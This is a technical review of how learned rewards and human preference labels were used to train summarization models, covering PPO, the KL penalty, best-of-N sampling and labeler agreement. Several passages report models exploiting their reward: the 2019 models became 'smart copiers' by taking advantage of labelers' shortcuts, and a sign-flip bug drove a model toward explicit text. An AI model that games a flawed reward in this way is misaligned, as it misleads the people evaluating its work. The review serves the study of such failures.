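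Böhm and colleagues released their code and a trained reward model. The documentation reports a Spearman correlation of 0.583 between the released model's rewards and the human scores, compared with 0.505 in the paper. It doesn't specify whether the higher figure excludes the summaries used for training. It also describes a linear model on BERT's vectors, while the paper describes a network with a hidden layer. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence of a better reward.

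However, the reward had almost no correlation with human scores on the one independent dataset on which it was later tested. *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) applied it to summaries of sets of ten news articles from the 2008 and 2009 evaluation campaigns. Yang Gao had also worked on the original reward. The reward's Spearman correlation with human scores was about zero on the 2008 data and 0.043 on the 2009 data. ROUGE-1, with four references per topic, reached 0.632 and 0.692. Even a simple comparison of word frequencies in the summary and the articles, which also needs no references, reached 0.333 and 0.386.

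The researchers say the reward failed because it was designed for summaries of single articles. It may also have failed because the human scores in this test measured how much important content a summary covered, whereas the reward model was trained mostly on judgments of language. Preprocessing may also have contributed. The researchers report removing common words and reducing the rest to their stems for all the baseline metrics. If they did this for the learned reward too, it was scoring text quite unlike the normal sentences it was trained on. The result shows that the reward can't be used as a general measure of summary quality, but it is weak evidence about how well the reward works for single CNN/DM articles.

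In the same paper, the researchers trained the same summarizer, NeuralTD, on three rewards that required no human ratings, but not on the learned reward. The reward that agreed best with human scores also produced the best summaries, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.376 on the 2008 data, compared with 0.348 and 0.353 for the other two. *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* (2019) similarly found that a reinforcement learner produced better summaries when its reward was better at identifying the top ones. Both results support the idea that better rewards yield better summaries, but both papers used ROUGE to judge the final output.

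Some researchers kept training on ROUGE despite its problems. *RewardsOfSum (2021)* concluded that using it as a reward "does not easily translate into improved performance" and proposed trying BERTScore, which also compares summaries with references. By then, Stiennon and colleagues had run a larger comparison of ROUGE with a reward learned from human judgments, using each to pick the best of many sampled summaries.

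## How is a language model trained against a learned reward?

Böhm and colleagues used their learned reward to train only the component that selects sentences, whereas the two OpenAI papers used a learned reward to train the network that writes the summary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and the later paper by Stiennon and colleagues both started with a large language model, which has learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Such a model already gives some probability to every possible continuation of a post, so it can serve as a policy before anyone trains it on summaries.

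### The training loop

Both teams followed the same basic procedure:

1. Sample several summaries of each text from the current model.
2. Ask labelers which summary is best.
3. Train a reward model to predict the labelers' choices.
4. Train the policy to earn a high reward, using an algorithm called PPO.
5. Collect comparisons of the new policy's summaries and repeat.

The last step is needed because training changes the policy's summaries, and a learned reward can be inaccurate on summaries unlike the rated ones, as Peyrard and Gurevych had found. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 65,000 comparisons. In roughly 8,700 of these, both summaries came from the same earlier PPO policy. They chose which models to sample from as the project went along, rather than repeating the steps on a fixed schedule.

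Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed this loop for simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. A person watched two clips of the policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained on the rewards it predicted. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on this paper and on both summarization papers.

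Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because, in some tasks, people found them easier to give than scores. Ziegler and colleagues first tried rating text from 1 to 10, but even good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy changed.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is a copy of the language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. This layer starts with random weights, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the network, whereas Böhm and colleagues kept BERT frozen. Overfitting was less of a risk with about 60,000 comparisons than with 2,500 rated summaries, but both OpenAI teams still made only one pass through their data.

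Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four summaries at a time, which spread the effort of reading the post over more candidates. The loss for each choice is

loss = −log [exp(reward of the chosen summary) / sum of exp(reward) over all four summaries]

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimizing the printed version would lower the reward of the summary that labelers chose, so the omission must be a misprint.

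If the four rewards are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, their exponentials add up to 5.974, and the model gives the first summary a probability of 2.718 / 5.974 = 0.455 of being chosen. The loss is 0.79 if the labeler chooses that summary and 2.29 if the labeler chooses the last one. With only two summaries, the formula becomes the pairwise loss that Böhm and colleagues used and that Stiennon and colleagues later returned to.

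Rewards learned this way have no natural zero, so the researchers had to choose one. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the starting model's summaries. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the reference summaries had an average reward of 0.

To test whether a reward learned from choices can replace the true one, Ziegler and colleagues used a task for which they knew the true reward. The policy continued passages from books, and a classifier trained on Amazon reviews took the place of human labelers, always choosing the continuation it scored as most positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a policy trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. This is a best case, because human labelers are much less consistent than a classifier.

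### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

A policy trained on the learned reward alone can drift into text that scores well but makes no sense. Both teams therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary, π is the probability that the policy assigns to that summary, and ρ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

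Suppose r is 2.0, β is 0.05 and the log ratio is 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, which leaves R = 1.3. A log ratio of 14 means that the policy is about 1.2 million times as likely as the starting model to write this summary. Because a summary's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making each token in a 48-token summary about a third more likely produces a ratio this large.

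The average log ratio over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. This divergence was 14.0 nats for the largest policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained.

The penalty has two purposes. It keeps the policy from producing summaries too different from those the reward model saw in training, and it encourages the policy to keep trying varied summaries rather than settling on one. Splitting the penalty into two terms, β log ρ − β log π, shows both effects. The first term favors text to which the starting model assigns high probability, and the second favors a policy that spreads its probability over many summaries.

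The penalty came from *Sequence Tutor*, in which Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) generated melodies and drug-like molecules. For the melodies, they trained one network to imitate existing examples, then trained a second to follow rules of music theory without moving too far from the first. Their objective was the reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying it by c gives the OpenAI objective, with c in place of β. They wanted the penalty because hand-written rewards are often untrustworthy, and because reinforcement learning otherwise overwrites what a network has learned from data. The idea goes back to KL control, a branch of control theory.

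Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then applied the penalty to human preferences in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on signs that people had enjoyed past conversations, such as positive sentiment and longer chats. The training used a fixed set of conversations, so the penalty also kept the policy close to replies for which there was some data. Both of Jaques's papers used forms of Q-learning, a different kind of algorithm from PPO, but the OpenAI teams could adopt the penalty without Q-learning.

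An accident at OpenAI in 2019 showed that the KL penalty keeps text fluent whatever the model is rewarded for. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model still wrote natural language even though it was trained to get the labelers' lowest ratings. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce it even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

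### The best possible policy

There is a formula for the policy with the highest average penalized reward:

π_opt = ρ × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ × exp(r / β) over all possible summaries, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the formula for R gives

R = β log Z − β log(π / π_opt)

The first term is the same for every summary. The second averages to β times the KL divergence of the policy from π_opt, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. So no other policy can do better than π_opt.

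The optimal policy reweights the summaries that the starting model could already write. If the starting model considers two summaries equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.05 makes the optimal policy exp(2), or 7.4, times as likely to write the higher-reward one. If the rewards differ by 1, the factor is exp(20), about 485 million, even though by the pairwise formula people should prefer the higher-reward summary only 73% of the time. At this β, the optimal policy therefore turns modest human preferences into near-certainties, and it amplifies the reward model's mistakes in the same way.

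Training may stop well short of the optimum. In the test with the Amazon classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by exp(r / β). After 2 million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, the trained policy still earned clearly less than the optimal policy with the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

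### Choosing the strength of the penalty

It's hard to predict how far the policy will move with a given β. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies with the same starting model and reward model but different values of β. The KL divergence was 3.8 nats with a β of 0.10, 9.4 with 0.07 and 19.0 with 0.05, so halving β increased the distance fivefold. Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with the same β could end at quite different distances with different random seeds.

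To make runs comparable, they sometimes chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2. β then rises by 2%, which strengthens the penalty. If the policy stays that far away, β doubles after about 35 adjustments. When the policy is closer than 10 nats, β falls, which weakens the penalty.

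Ziegler and colleagues used the controller when training models to continue book passages in a particular style, with targets of 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text. For summarization, they fixed β at 0.1 on CNN/DM and 0.03 on TL;DR. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. These values aren't directly comparable because the two teams scaled their rewards differently, and doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

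### PPO for text

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a general reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. When the policy is a language model, each token is an action and each complete summary is an episode, or one attempt at the task. The reward model scores the summary only after the last token, so PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed.

For this it uses a value function, a network that reads the post and the summary so far and predicts the reward that the finished summary will earn. Suppose the prediction is 0.8 before a token and 1.1 after it. The token seems to have improved the summary by 0.3, but the predictions may be wrong, so PPO also counts the changes that follow, with gradually decreasing weight. In the 2020 runs, each further step reduced the weight by a factor of 0.95. If the next two changes are −0.2 and 0.4, and the summary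 then ends, the token's credit is

0.3 − 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 0.4 = 0.47

This number is the token's advantage. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Paulus and colleagues, by contrast, gave every word of a sampled summary the same credit.

Sampling and scoring summaries takes time, so both teams used each batch for four rounds of updates. After the first round, however, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the summaries, and the advantages become less reliable. PPO handles this by limiting how much it can gain from changing any token's probability. It divides the token's current probability by the one it had when the policy sampled it, then maximizes the smaller of two quantities:

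ratio × advantage

ratio limited to the range 0.8 to 1.2 × advantage

The usual limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops increasing once that probability rises to 0.12 for a positive advantage, or falls to 0.08 for a negative one.

The KL penalty is still needed because the limit applies to each batch separately. A summarization run in 2019 had about 3,900 batches, so many small changes could add up to a large one. Only the KL penalty discourages this, because it always measures the distance from the same frozen model.

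### Best-of-N sampling

A learned reward can also improve summaries without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised baseline generates N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare rewards and to produce summaries for labelers to judge. It takes more compute, since each finished summary requires N samples, but it has no penalty or learning rate to tune. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so it is a fair way to compare ROUGE with a learned reward on a different scale.

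Stiennon and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the baseline with the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

The formula gives 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. To derive it, we can rank all the summaries the baseline might write and give each a position u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, so its probability density is 1. The best of N samples has density N × u^(N−1), so the log ratio of the two densities is log N + (N − 1) log u. For the best of N samples, log u averages −1/N, so the log ratio averages log N − (N − 1)/N.

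Other researchers later treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The derivation treats the ranking as continuous, which assumes that the model never writes the same summary twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However large N is, best-of-N sampling can at most double the probability of the better output, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats at N = 64 and keeps growing with N.

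The formula is nearly exact when samples rarely repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two independent samples are identical. At N = 64, the error is below 0.1 nats if that probability is less than about 1 in 80,000. For most posts, summaries of several dozen tokens probably meet this condition, so 3.2 nats is likely a good estimate for the 2020 experiments.

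Best-of-N sampling stays much closer to the starting model in KL divergence than PPO does. According to the formula, best-of-N would need more than 3 million samples per post to reach the 14 nats of the largest PPO policy. Yet Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and PPO summaries had the same average reward, labelers considered them about equally good. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods improve summaries.

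### What changed between 2019 and 2020

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of policy | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting model | pretrained GPT-2 | supervised baseline |
| Choice given to labelers | best of four | better of two |
| Collection of labels | online, during training | in batches |
| Value function | shares a network with the policy | separate network |
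| Training length | 2 million episodes | 1 million episodes |

Parameters are the weights that training adjusts. GPT-2 was OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the 2020 models had a similar design to its successor, GPT-3. So many settings changed between the two papers that comparing their results can't show how much each change mattered.

The starting model also determines what the KL penalty favors. In 2019, the main models started from GPT-2 without any training on reference summaries. The researchers appended "TL;DR:" to each text to prompt a summary, and the penalty kept the policy close to what GPT-2 would write next. They also tried starting from a supervised baseline, which became the standard approach in 2020. With a supervised starting model, the penalty favored text resembling the reference summaries, even though the reward no longer depended on them. Reinforcement learning needed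 only posts, so Stiennon and colleagues could use a larger set of 287,790, including many whose reference summaries they had filtered out.

Stiennon and colleagues tested one of the changes separately and found that the policy got more reward when the value function had its own network. With a shared network, early updates to the value function can damage what the policy learned in pretraining. A separate network can also start as a copy of the reward model, which has already been trained to judge summaries. But it takes more memory, because training then involves a policy, a value function, a reward model and a frozen starting model, all of the same size. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

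Ziegler and colleagues had tried to save computation another way, by using one network as both policy and reward model. They couldn't make it work because the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy had 2 million episodes. Keeping the network good at both tasks would have required many passes through the labels, which would have caused overfitting.

The researchers collected labels online, meaning that people compared the current policy's summaries while it was still training. Halfway through a run, the labelers had supplied three-quarters of the labels planned for after training began. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time from a fresh copy of GPT-2, and training paused if the labelers fell behind.

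Online collection seemed to produce better summaries. When each model was trained with 60,000 labels, the online model won 64% of comparisons on TL;DR and 65% on CNN/DM against a model whose labels all came from the starting model's summaries. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR.) But each model came from a single expensive training run, and the researchers warn that results varied considerably between runs.

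The online system was also hard to manage. A bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy training could ruin a run, and bad labels could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in large batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains. Stiennon and colleagues did so, which also gave them time to check the labelers' work.

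## Why did the 2019 OpenAI models copy, and how was the labeling changed?

In 2019, labelers preferred the summaries of Ziegler and colleagues' models to human-written references, even though the models had mostly copied sentences from the source. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the models were meant to learn, so OpenAI changed its labeling procedure in 2020.

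For each comparison, OpenAI summarized 1,024 test articles or posts with both systems and asked three labelers to pick the better summary in each pair. The table shows how often the majority chose the summary from the model trained with 60,000 labels.

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| supervised baseline trained further with 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
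| reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

Majority votes exaggerate preferences. If each labeler independently had an 88% chance of choosing the model's summary, it would win the majority vote on 96% of the articles. Still, the labelers clearly liked these summaries better than the references. They liked lead-3 even more, preferring it to the references on 97% of the TL;DR posts and 89% of the CNN/DM articles.

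It's much less clear how the number of labels affected the results. On TL;DR, the 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label model 79% of the time but the 30,000-label model only 40% of the time. On CNN/DM, it beat them 47% and 62% of the time, respectively. With 1,024 articles, the choice of articles gives a standard error of only about 1.6 percentage points, so most of this inconsistency probably comes from differences between training runs. Another run could easily have reversed Lead-3's narrow win on TL;DR, but probably not the lopsided results in the table.

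On CNN/DM, the 60,000-label model had a ROUGE-1 of 37.4, below the supervised baseline (39.5) and lead-3 (40.4). When Böhm and colleagues found a similar conflict between ROUGE and human ratings, they trusted the ratings, but the OpenAI researchers also had doubts about their labelers. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, they wrote that they found the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

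### How much did the models copy?

The next table combines the copying rates from the post with the researchers' own check of 30 summaries per dataset. They counted a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

| Model | Copied sentences, TL;DR | Copied sentences, CNN/DM | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
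| 60,000 labels | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| supervised baseline | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| supervised, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| reference summaries | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |

Copied sentences usually stay true in a summary. The supervised baseline paraphrased much more, but it often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together.

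Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because they chose which sentences to copy. On CNN/DM, 78% of the summaries began with the first three words of the article. That fell to 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". On TL;DR, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post began with a greeting or a filler word such as "hello" or "okay". But GPT-2 hardly ever copied these openings even before it was trained on human judgments, so the researchers acknowledge they can't show that the reward model learned anything more than to reward copying.

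### Two explanations for the copying

The researchers' first explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Their written instructions told labelers that a bad summary "includes information that doesn't appear in the text", and for news articles also warned against altered quotations. The instructions didn't discourage copying. GPT-2 already copied a sentence occasionally, and the results were accurate, so training made copying more common.

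Only 8 of 30 summaries from the supervised baseline on TL;DR were accurate, so a careful labeler who followed the instructions would usually have preferred the copied summary. This explains the copying model's 97% win rate over the baseline quite well.

The reason the starting model mattered so much is less clear. On TL;DR, the supervised baseline and GPT-2 copied about as many sentences as each other (3% and 4%). Training with 60,000 labels raised the supervised model's rate to only 6%, but GPT-2's to 71%. The KL penalty may be part of the reason, because with a supervised starting model it favored text like the reference summaries, which almost never contain copied sentences.

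Labelers preferred copied sentences to the references, which the researchers considered accurate, so accuracy alone can't explain the preference. The researchers' second explanation is that labelers were in a hurry. Checking a paraphrase requires understanding the source, but a labeler can recognize a copied sentence at a glance. The post describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." If enough labelers used it, the reward model would learn to score copying highly and the policy would learn to copy.

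The evidence for this shortcut is indirect. The researchers inferred it from the labelers' choices and from their own disagreement with those choices. They report no labeling times that would show people were rushing. The evaluation couldn't reveal the problem because workers from the same company supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", since a model can score well by exploiting quirks of the labeling process.

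### Checking labels while a model trains

The labels came from Scale AI, a company that hires people to label data. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into its freelancers' real work as a test and dropped those who did badly on it.

Online collection weakened this check in two ways. OpenAI usually needed labels about 30 minutes after generating the summaries, which was often too soon for Scale to identify unreliable workers first. The test questions also all used summaries from GPT-2 before training, and as the policy changed, its summaries looked less like them. A worker could in principle have told the two apart, and could also have passed the test while using a shortcut that only worked on the newer, copied summaries.

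The researchers later measured label quality on 100 questions from each of two tasks. Each question had four options, so random choices would agree 25% of the time.

| Who chose the same option | Positive continuations | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| a researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but its table gives those figures for pairs of labelers. The table is probably right, since it lists every kind of pair with its margin of error.

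The corrected figures make the second explanation more plausible. On TL;DR, labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as we would expect if they shared a standard that the researchers didn't. But the difference is 8 percentage points and one of the two figures has a margin of 5, so it could be due to chance. The questions also used summaries from the untrained GPT-2, which rarely copied, so they are weak evidence of how people judged copied summaries.

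Even the researchers disagreed with each other on almost four questions in ten. They found it hard to choose when one summary was inaccurate and another left out the main point. They suggested making the task less ambiguous by asking labelers to describe a summary's problems or correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still accept that each has found a real one.

### The labeling procedure in 2020

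Stiennon and colleagues still had labelers compare summaries, but they reorganized the labeling process. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a small group of labelers, and used the discussions to write detailed instructions. They then hired more people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, including Scale.

New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay. The researchers paid labelers by the hour, so finishing more comparisons didn't earn them more, but the minimum speed still limited how long they could spend on each one.

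Before seeing the post, labelers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities people would miss if they already knew the story. It probably also made copying a less reliable way to get a good rating, because a sentence copied from the middle of a post can be confusing on its own. Labelers then read the post and recorded on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

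The new instructions also placed accuracy third in a list of six qualities, ordered roughly by importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. An accurate summary that missed the point could now lose to one with a small error.

One hard case came from a woman who was about to shop for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she feared she would cry and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary incorrectly mentioned doubts about trying on dresses but also covered her trouble with the bridal party. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three the second.

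The switch to large batches let the researchers check the labels more closely. Between 10 and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare answers and show labelers where they disagreed. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, come to office hours or have a video call with a researcher. Most batches also included comparisons between the supervised baseline and the references. The win rate in these comparisons stayed about the same over the project, which suggests that labelers' standards didn't drift.

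All this was expensive. The training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a lot of the researchers' time as well.

### How good were the new labels?

When comparing pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, labelers agreed with researchers 77% (±2 points) of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4 points) of the time. Labelers therefore matched the researchers' choices about as well as another researcher would. Across all the training data, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

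These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019 because random choices between two summaries agree half the time. A rough way to adjust for this is to calculate how far each figure lies between chance and perfect agreement:

2019, researcher and labeler: (38 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 17%

2020, researcher and labeler: (77 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 54%

The same calculation for pairs of researchers gives 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020. By this measure, the task was about as hard for the researchers in both years, but the labelers' choices became much closer to theirs. The summaries and instructions also changed, so the procedure may not be the only cause of the improvement.

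Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison, so some of their initial disagreements must have been oversights rather than differences in taste.

Most comparisons got only one label. Where comparisons had enough repeated labels, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent mistakes would produce about the same increase. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and everyone, including the researchers, independently finds it 83% of the time. Two people then agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time. The majority of three labelers is right 92% of the time, so it agrees with a researcher 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78% of the time. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, but the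 close match suggests that extra labels per comparison could have removed many errors. The researchers chose to label more comparisons instead.

They also tried removing the less reliable labels, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, though keeping them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the labelers who agreed least with the others didn't help either. This makes sense if the mistakes are mostly random, since labels that are right only 60% of the time still push the reward model in the right direction on average.

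High agreement with the researchers shows that labelers learned the researchers' standard, but not that the standard is right. Stiennon and colleagues thought it was fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but they warned against using researchers' judgments as the gold standard for tasks where people disagree more.

### Did the new labels stop the copying?

The 2020 models copied much less, but better labels may not be the main reason. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by finding the longest series of word pairs that appears in the same order in both the post and the summary, then dividing its length by the number of word pairs in the summary. A summary made of whole sentences copied from the post in their original order would score close to 100%.

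On TL;DR, reinforcement learning raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 49% to 53% but lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's from 49% to 46%. So training on human feedback no longer turned models into copiers. However, these models started from supervised baselines, and a 2019 model that also started from one copied only 6% of its sentences on TL;DR, even after training with the old labels. The 48-token limit probably discouraged copying too, because it left room for only two or three ordinary sentences. No one trained a 2020 model with 2019-style labels, so we can't separate these causes.

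When labelers compared two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline in 2020, they chose the one that copied more 58% of the time. The researchers did so 62% of the time, with a margin of 4 points. Careful readers may prefer copied phrases because they are more likely to be accurate, so a preference for copying isn't necessarily a sign of careless work.

### Were the labelers wrong to prefer lead-3?

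The researchers had a chance to test this on CNN/DM when the newly trained labelers also preferred lead-3 to the references. On a scale from 1 to 7, lead-3 received an average of 6.23 and the references 5.54. Part of the gap was due to length, as lead-3 averaged 475 characters and the references 314. Lead-3's ratings rose by about 0.34 for every 100 extra characters, so shortening it to 314 characters should lower its average to

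6.23 − 0.34 × 1.61 = 5.68

Lead-3 still comes out slightly ahead. The researchers then checked for labeler mistakes. In 20 of 143 cases, lead-3 scored at least 3 points higher than the reference; the reverse was true in only 7. Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key point, and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. These faults probably arose because the references are highlights from news sites. The writers often assumed that readers had seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include.

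Leaving out these 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5, most of the 0.69 gap. That somewhat overstates their importance, because the 7 cases in the other direction are still counted. Stiennon and colleagues still concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably and that it may be a mistake to treat the highlights as reference summaries.

This weakens the complaint in OpenAI's 2019 post, at least for news. The labelers may still have been rushing, but their preference for lead-3 over the CNN/DM references isn't good evidence that they were, since people who were trained, paid by the hour and closely supervised had the same preference.

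The complaint is better supported on TL;DR. The 2020 labelers rated simple extractive baselines poorly, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred lead-3 to the references on 97% of posts. But the two studies used different references. Stiennon and colleagues had dropped more than half of the usable posts because of problems with their summaries, including length, and found that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. Ziegler and colleagues mention no such filter, and their setup made the generated summaries 55 to 75 tokens long. Some of the 97% may therefore reflect a fair preference for a longer summary over a very short one.

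Later researchers found more problems with the news references. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers summarized 50 articles from CNN/DM and 50 from another news dataset, XSUM. Mechanical Turk workers rated the writers' summaries much higher than the original references. In an example from *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), an article mentions two incidents within several months, but the human-written reference invents a detail by making it "three months". *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) considered the original references too poor and replaced them with summaries written by large language models.

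Human-written summaries don't always rate worse than those by language models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human references were more informative and faithful, while the models' summaries were more coherent and concise. The humans' advantage in factual reliability grew when the fact-checking used outside knowledge. This may partly explain the conflicting results, because a journalist's highlight can include a true fact missing from the article, and a labeler who sees only the article will count it as invented.

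### Which labels are worth keeping?

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) later used the 2020 dataset to study how disagreement among labelers affects a reward model. Their paper, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the comparisons that several people had labeled. In one comparison, 22 people split evenly between two summaries of a question about a road trip, while in another, all 22 rejected the same summary.

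The researchers trained four reward models, each on a different set of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering the full range, and a random set. On 1,267 held-out comparisons, the model trained on the full-range set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate.

They also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of CNN/DM summaries. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Spearman's. "Consistency" means factual agreement with the article.

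| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a reward model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial differences, while training on close calls teaches it finer ones. Their results fit this idea for coherence and relevance, but they are noisy. For example, the random and full-range sets had nearly the same mix of agreement, yet the rewards trained on them had correlations with consistency of 0.69 and 0.35, respectively. A small summarizer trained with the full-range reward also produced the best summaries, but they measured this with ROUGE.

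The poor results of the low-agreement set are consistent with the 2020 finding that low-confidence labels helped. When voters are evenly split, the winning label is close to random, so a model trained only on such labels has little to learn from. Stiennon and colleagues instead added their uncertain labels to a much larger number of better ones.

Filtering can work when there is a better judge than the original labeler. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People agreed with 86% of the labels they kept and 92% of those they reversed. With a single, weaker reward model, people agreed with only 69% and 57%, so many of its reversals would have introduced new mistakes.

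Filtering also helped with labels written by a small language model. In one experiment in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model trained on the small model's most confident 30% of labels averaged 70.0% accuracy, compared with 66.7% with all of them and 65.7% with human labels. This is the opposite of what happened in 2020, but machine labels are cheap enough to discard, and a model's confidence may be a better sign of accuracy than a person's. The accuracy measure also relies on a "gold" reward rather than new human judgments.

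Another option is to keep uncertain labels but train on them differently. The 2020 labelers recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that training on the strength of preferences makes reward models better calibrated and much less likely to be confidently wrong. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each labeler's reliability during training. This made models more robust to inconsistent labels, but its benefits for larger models have not been tested.

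All these methods depend on knowing which labels are wrong, and disagreement is an imperfect guide. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies, are noisy, but some of those labels may reflect different tastes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a label that differs from other people's isn't necessarily a mistake, and that it is still unclear exactly how label quality relates to the quality of the trained model.

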